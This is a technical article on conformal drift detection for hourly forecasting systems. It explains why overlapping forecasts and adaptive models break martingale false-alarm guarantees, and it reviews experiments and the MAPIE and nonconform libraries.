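The score of a forecast is the sum of its 96 squared errors, each divided by its expected variance. On hourly data, a forecast issued at noon on Monday runs until noon on Friday. The forecast issued an hour later covers 95 of the same 96 outcomes. Suppose the forecasts are perfect apart from random noise, which is independent from hour to hour and never changes. If z_i is the squared, scaled noise in hour i, the score of the forecast issued at hour t is

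s_t = z_{t+1} + z_{t+2} + … + z_{t+96}.

The next score drops the first term and adds a new one at the end, so the scores form a moving sum. Two scores issued k steps apart have a correlation of (96 − k)/96, which is 0.99 for neighbours and zero from 96 steps onwards. Every pair of scores in an exchangeable sequence has the same joint distribution, so these scores are not exchangeable, even though nothing about the data or the forecasts has changed.

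The bettor profits because one very large error raises 96 scores in a row, so small p-values come in runs. Four successive p-values of 0.05 multiply the wealth of a power bet with ε = 0.5 by 25, enough to take it from 1 past the alarm threshold of 20. Such runs are common in a moving sum, whereas four independent p-values would all be at or below 0.05 with probability 1 in 160,000.

Ville's inequality remains true, but its premise fails, because the shared outcomes make these bets favourable instead of fair.

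Han and colleagues isolated the effect in a simulation that changed only whether successive forecasts share outcomes. They ran each version 60 times for 20,000 steps, with no drift. If the scores were exchangeable, on average at most 3 of the 60 runs would raise an alarm. They used the standard martingale, with a growing reference sample and no resets. The last two columns compare two samples of about 208 scores, one made up of every 96th score and the other a block of consecutive scores.

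| Forecaster | Outcomes | Runs with an alarm | Alarms, every 96th score | Alarms, consecutive scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the truth | separate | 2 or 3 of 60 | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Knows the truth | shared | 58 or 59 of 60 | 0.9% | 73.5% |
| Learns | separate | 1 or 2 of 60 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Learns | shared | 54 or 55 of 60 | 0.3% | 71.9% |

Taking every 96th score restores the guarantee for the forecaster that knows the truth, because these scores use separate blocks of outcomes and are therefore independent. There is no such proof for the learning forecaster, because its state carries information from earlier outcomes into later scores.

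Counting only one hourly forecast in 96 makes the alarm much slower. The coverage bet needs 67 observations to detect a doubled miss rate, and collecting them would take 6,400 hours, or almost nine months.

Switching to the coverage bet doesn't help if the forecasts still overlap, because that bet's null hypothesis limits the probability of a miss given everything the bettor has seen. Before the last outcome of a 96-hour forecast arrives, she has seen the other 95, which help her predict a large total error. An operator who needs a fast alarm can bet on the one-step forecasts alone, whose outcomes don't overlap, but this alarm may fail to detect a change that affects only the longer forecasts.

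### What happened on the five recorded streams

The standard martingale raised an alarm in all 180 runs on the real streams. If the data were exchangeable, it would do so in at most 9 on average. The runs combine three models, five streams, three random seeds, two feedback schedules and two settings of the adapter. They are far from independent, since they all replay the same five recordings.

Raising the threshold does not help, because with the adapter's usual setting, wealth passed one million in all 90 runs and 100 million in 80 of them. Han and colleagues found that the power bet with ε = 0.1 kept the number of alarms near the permitted level, with 5 alarms in 90 runs. But 60% of the way through each run, its log wealth was more than 10,000 below the threshold, so it would be very unlikely to detect a real change soon afterwards.

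The null hypothesis is exchangeability. These streams violate it and the martingale detected the violation, so it would be wrong to count all 180 alarms as errors. Some of the streams may also contain real drift, since nobody has confirmed that they are unchanged. But if an alarm always goes off, an operator cannot use it to tell whether the forecasts have become worse.

Shared outcomes only partly explain the alarms. One-step forecasts share no outcomes, yet their errors set off alarms in 27 of 45 runs. The forecasting models' own errors also set off alarms without any adapter, in 45 of 45 runs when Han and colleagues scaled the errors by their size in the training data and in 39 of 45 when they used the latest 250 errors instead. Shuffling the forecast errors over a whole run reduced the alarms from 45 of 45 to 5 or 8, depending on the feedback schedule, so most of the evidence came from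 the order of the data.

Using only forecasts 96 steps apart reduced the alarms here too. Among blocks of consecutive scores, 63% raised an alarm with immediate feedback and 67% with delayed feedback. Among sequences of equally many scores taken 96 steps apart, 3.2% and 4.4% did. These last two rates do not show that the guarantee holds, even though both are below 5%. Each run supplies 96 overlapping choices of starting point, so the rates describe a few recordings and do not estimate a false-alarm probability. They also differed between streams, and for weather alone they were 13% and 19%. For the models without an adapter, scored on the training scale, using one forecast in 96 still led to alarms in 26 of 45 runs. Spacing out the forecasts removes the shared outcomes, but not seasons, slow swings in the errors or real drift.

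### A model that adapts can hide a change

Adaptation can set off an alarm when the data distribution has not changed. In one simulation with independent noise and fixed parameters, the full system raised an alarm in all 60 runs because the adapter was still learning the size of the noise. As its estimate fell towards the true value, the average score rose from 90.2 to 96.1, so each new score tended to rank above the earlier ones. With a warm-up of 2,000 steps instead of 500, none of the 60 runs raised an alarm.

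Adaptation can also remove the evidence of a real change. Han and colleagues added a lasting change to the real streams and ran an e-detector with a threshold of 400 on the errors of the original, frozen models and on those of the adapting system. Within 960 steps, the detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs on the frozen models' errors and in no runs on the adapting system's errors. It raised no alarms in that time on the same streams without the added change. The adapter adjusted to the change within about 96 steps, while the frozen models' scores stayed at 14 to 17 times their normal level for 2,000 steps.

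If the adapter has restored good forecasts, the lack of an alarm on its errors correctly reflects its current accuracy. On four of the streams, its error after the change was 16% to 73% of the frozen model's. On the weather stream, its error was 2 to 323 times the frozen model's. The score can stay normal even when errors are this large, because it divides each error by the variance that the adapter predicts, and that variance grows with the errors.

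An operator of an adapting model should therefore keep a frozen copy, monitor the copy's errors for changes in the world, and check separately whether the adapting model still forecasts better than the copy. The e-detector's lower limit on the average run length does not hold on these streams either, because the frozen copy's errors are dependent. Over the rest of each run, a version that used only every 96th score raised alarms in 43 of 45 changed streams but also in 8 of 45 unchanged ones.

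### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, applies the same idea of constant correction to prediction sets. It widens the sets after a miss and narrows them after a hit. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, write the rule as

q_{t+1} = q_t + η × (err_t − α),

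where q_t is the threshold for the score, err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 1 megawatt, a miss adds 0.9 megawatts to the threshold of the demand forecast and a hit subtracts 0.1.

Adding up the rule over T steps gives

q_{T+1} − q_1 = η × (number of misses − αT).

If the scores have an upper limit, the left side stays bounded, because a threshold above the limit never misses and a negative threshold always misses. Dividing by ηT shows that the average miss rate approaches α. This result does not require exchangeability and holds even if an adversary chooses the data.

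The better the sets adapt to a change, the less evidence of it their coverage errors contain, which makes those errors a poor basis for an alarm. Suppose the spread of normally distributed forecast errors doubles, so that the right threshold rises from 4 megawatts to 8. By the formula, the sets miss 4/η more outcomes than the nominal rate implies while the threshold adjusts. With η = 1, that is only four extra misses. By a rough calculation, even a bettor who knew the miss probability at every step could expect a log wealth of only about 2, and an alarm with δ = 0.05 requires 3.0. With η = 0.1, there are 40 extra misses and the expected log wealth is about 20, so the change is easy to detect.

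The usual null hypothesis can also fail when there is no drift. After ten hits in a row, a threshold with η = 1 falls from 4 megawatts to 3, and the next set misses with a probability of 22%. A bettor who follows the threshold can profit from this higher miss rate. A monitor should instead compare a frozen model's scores with the original calibration sample, because the threshold does not affect that comparison. The operator should also watch the threshold, since intervals that have doubled in width may be useless even if they contain the true value 90% of the time.

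Correct average coverage is a weak guarantee. A method that returns the set of all possible values nine times out of ten and the empty set once has coverage of exactly 90% without looking at the data. Liang, Ren and Chen therefore measure how far coverage at each step, given the past, is from its target, and call the sum of the expected distances the training-conditional regret. In this example, coverage is 100% nine times and 0% once, so its average distance from a 90% target is (9 × 0.1 + 0.9)/10 = 0.18.

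The DriftOCP algorithm uses drift detection to decide which past scores stay in the calibration sample. Its regret is within a logarithmic factor of the best that any method can guarantee, for both sudden changes and smooth drift. With this algorithm, a false alarm mainly makes the prediction sets less precise, because they then depend on a smaller sample, and a late alarm leaves outdated scores in the sample for longer. The theory assumes independent data, so it does not cover overlapping forecasts.

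### What a reset does to the next guarantee

The simplest response to an alarm is to reset the wealth to 1 and continue. If the stream is exchangeable and the reference sample keeps growing, later p-values are independent of the alarm, so the chance of k false alarms is at most δ^k. With δ = 0.05, the expected number of false alarms over an unlimited time is at most 0.053. But if the alarm was correct, the old and new scores still differ, and the restarted test may detect the same change again. An operator who starts afresh after every repair also takes on a new 5% risk of a false alarm each time, or about one false alarm in twenty repairs.

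Recalibration replaces the reference sample, and the scores leading up to the alarm are a poor replacement. Suppose five misses in a row have caused a false alarm, and the operator recalibrates on the latest 50 scores. About 9 or 10 of them will lie above the old threshold instead of the expected 5, so the new sets will be too wide. After a real change, the latest 50 scores may include many from before the change, which makes the sets too narrow. If the data are independent, scores that arrive after the alarm avoid both problems, because the alarm depends only on past data. Collecting them takes time, and a small new sample can by chance be as unrepresentative as the original one.

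Retraining changes the score function, so old scores are not comparable with new ones. The operator has to use the new model to score a new reference sample that it was not trained on, then start a new alarm with a wealth of 1. The new guarantee is relative to this sample. If the sample comes from a bad period, such as a sensor fault, the alarm will treat the fault as normal. For covariate shift, the weighted martingales of Prinster and colleagues avoid a separate reset by including the planned adaptation in the null hypothesis.

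### Damage from automatic responses

In the system that Han and colleagues tested, an alarm made the adapter learn faster for 50 steps. The alarm multiplied the adapter's uncertainty about its corrections by four, increased the assumed rate of change tenfold and, on most streams, shortened the adapter's memory. Learning faster is sensible after a real change but harmful when the latest errors come from a brief disturbance.

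The weather record contains such a disturbance, which lasts about three steps. With immediate feedback, the automatic response turned it into a runaway error for two of the three models, with every random seed. Across all 450 runs, including some with deliberately corrupted feedback, 60 ended in a runaway error with the response and none without it. Immediate feedback is impossible in practice, however, because it gives the adapter outcomes that have not happened yet. With a realistic delay of 96 steps, 2 runs ended in a runaway error with the response and 1 without it.

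The response still did harm when feedback was delayed. The table shows the mean squared error on the uncorrupted weather stream, with the last three columns averaged over 20 random seeds.

| Model | Frozen | Adapter, no alarm | Adapter with alarm and response | Same, without the fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.16 | 5.75 | 8.74 | 2.33 |
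| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 1.63 | 0.32 |

The full response made forecasts worse than no response did, for every model and seed. Leaving out the fourfold increase in uncertainty removed most or all of the damage, but not adapting at all was still the best choice on this stream. Under the two realistic feedback schedules, the adapter did worse than the frozen model in 29 of 30 combinations of schedule, model and stream.

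This adapter is weak, so the result does not count against adaptation in general. A different method, ORCA, reduced the frozen models' error by 5% to 29% on all four other streams with delayed feedback. Its errors still set off the standard martingale in all 45 runs, so useful adaptation does not restore the false-alarm guarantee.

In an exploratory follow-up, Han and colleagues also tested a protection that needs no alarm. It averages the frozen and adapted forecasts, weighting each according to its past errors. With delayed feedback, its error was within 0.3% of the frozen model's in the median run and 17.7% higher in the worst run. It gave little protection when the feedback was wrong for a long period, because the weights were then based on the wrong outcomes. Even so, limiting the effect of any response looks safer than relying on an alarm whose assumptions fail.

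### Tests in MAPIE and nonconform

Operators can run many of these alarms with existing software. MAPIE, a Python library for conformal prediction, offers three kinds of test, described in its *Exchangeability Tests*. Permutation tests check a fixed dataset by comparing it with shuffled copies. Online martingales, which use either the Simple Jumper or a plug-in bet, rank each new score among all earlier ones. The third kind, risk monitoring, follows Podkopaev and Ramdas.

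According to MAPIE's *Exchangeability Testing*, the martingale test by default gives no verdict for the first 100 observations, and a rejection is permanent even if wealth later falls. The verdict "exchangeable" means only that no rejection has occurred so far. Risk monitoring by default adds a tolerance of 5 percentage points to an upper bound on the reference risk. With 1,000 reference observations, that bound is about 4.3 points above the measured risk. If the sets missed 10% of outcomes in the reference data, the limit is therefore about 19.3%, and detecting a rise in the miss rate to 20% could take tens of thousands of observations.

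MAPIE's p-value also differs slightly from the exact one because it counts the new score as 1, while the exact formula counts it as a random fraction. Without ties, this makes the p-value too large by 1/(2(n + 1)) on average, where n is the number of earlier scores. Bets on small p-values become slightly conservative, but the Simple Jumper also bets on large ones, and its expected wealth after ten exchangeable observations is about 1.27 instead of 1. Ville's inequality therefore does not strictly apply. The excess arises mainly at the start, when n is small, and multiplying the 1 by the random fraction would remove it.

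The package nonconform converts the output of anomaly detectors into conformal p-values. It includes power bets, a mixture of them and the Simple Jumper, with optional restarts that keep the false-alarm probability below δ when the p-values are valid. The package's *Exchangeability Martingales* warns that the software does not correct p-values made invalid by dependence over time or by retraining. It also advises users with a fixed calibration sample to treat alarms as monitoring signals unless they have justified the p-values separately.

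That warning applies to the package's own introductory example, which compares a stream with a fixed sample of 60 scores. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) also calls its fixed-sample plots illustrative. A third package, online_cp, has a plug-in bet that starts cautiously by mixing the estimated density with a uniform one until it has enough p-values (online_cp, *Conformal Test Martingales*).

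Both MAPIE and nonconform leave the response to the user. After an alarm, MAPIE's *Exchangeability Testing* recommends looking for the source of the shift, retraining or recalibrating if appropriate, and testing again on representative data. Hennhöfer and colleagues deliberately keep retraining out of the martingale code. Keeping it separate is a good default, given the damage in the weather experiment.

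None of this evidence comes from live use. Han and colleagues replayed public recordings, so nobody depended on the forecasts or had to decide what to do about an alarm. MAPIE's *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier* uses 2,400 computer-generated observations, despite its title. The Simple Jumper raised an alarm 192 observations after a mild planted shift, and the plug-in bet took 409. After a stronger shift, they took 66 and 173. The plug-in bet was slower both times, although the accompanying text describes it as often faster. Hennhöfer and colleagues used a benchmark dataset and raised the share of anomalies themselves. A record of field use would also need to show what each alarm led to, how long the repair took and whether coverage recovered.
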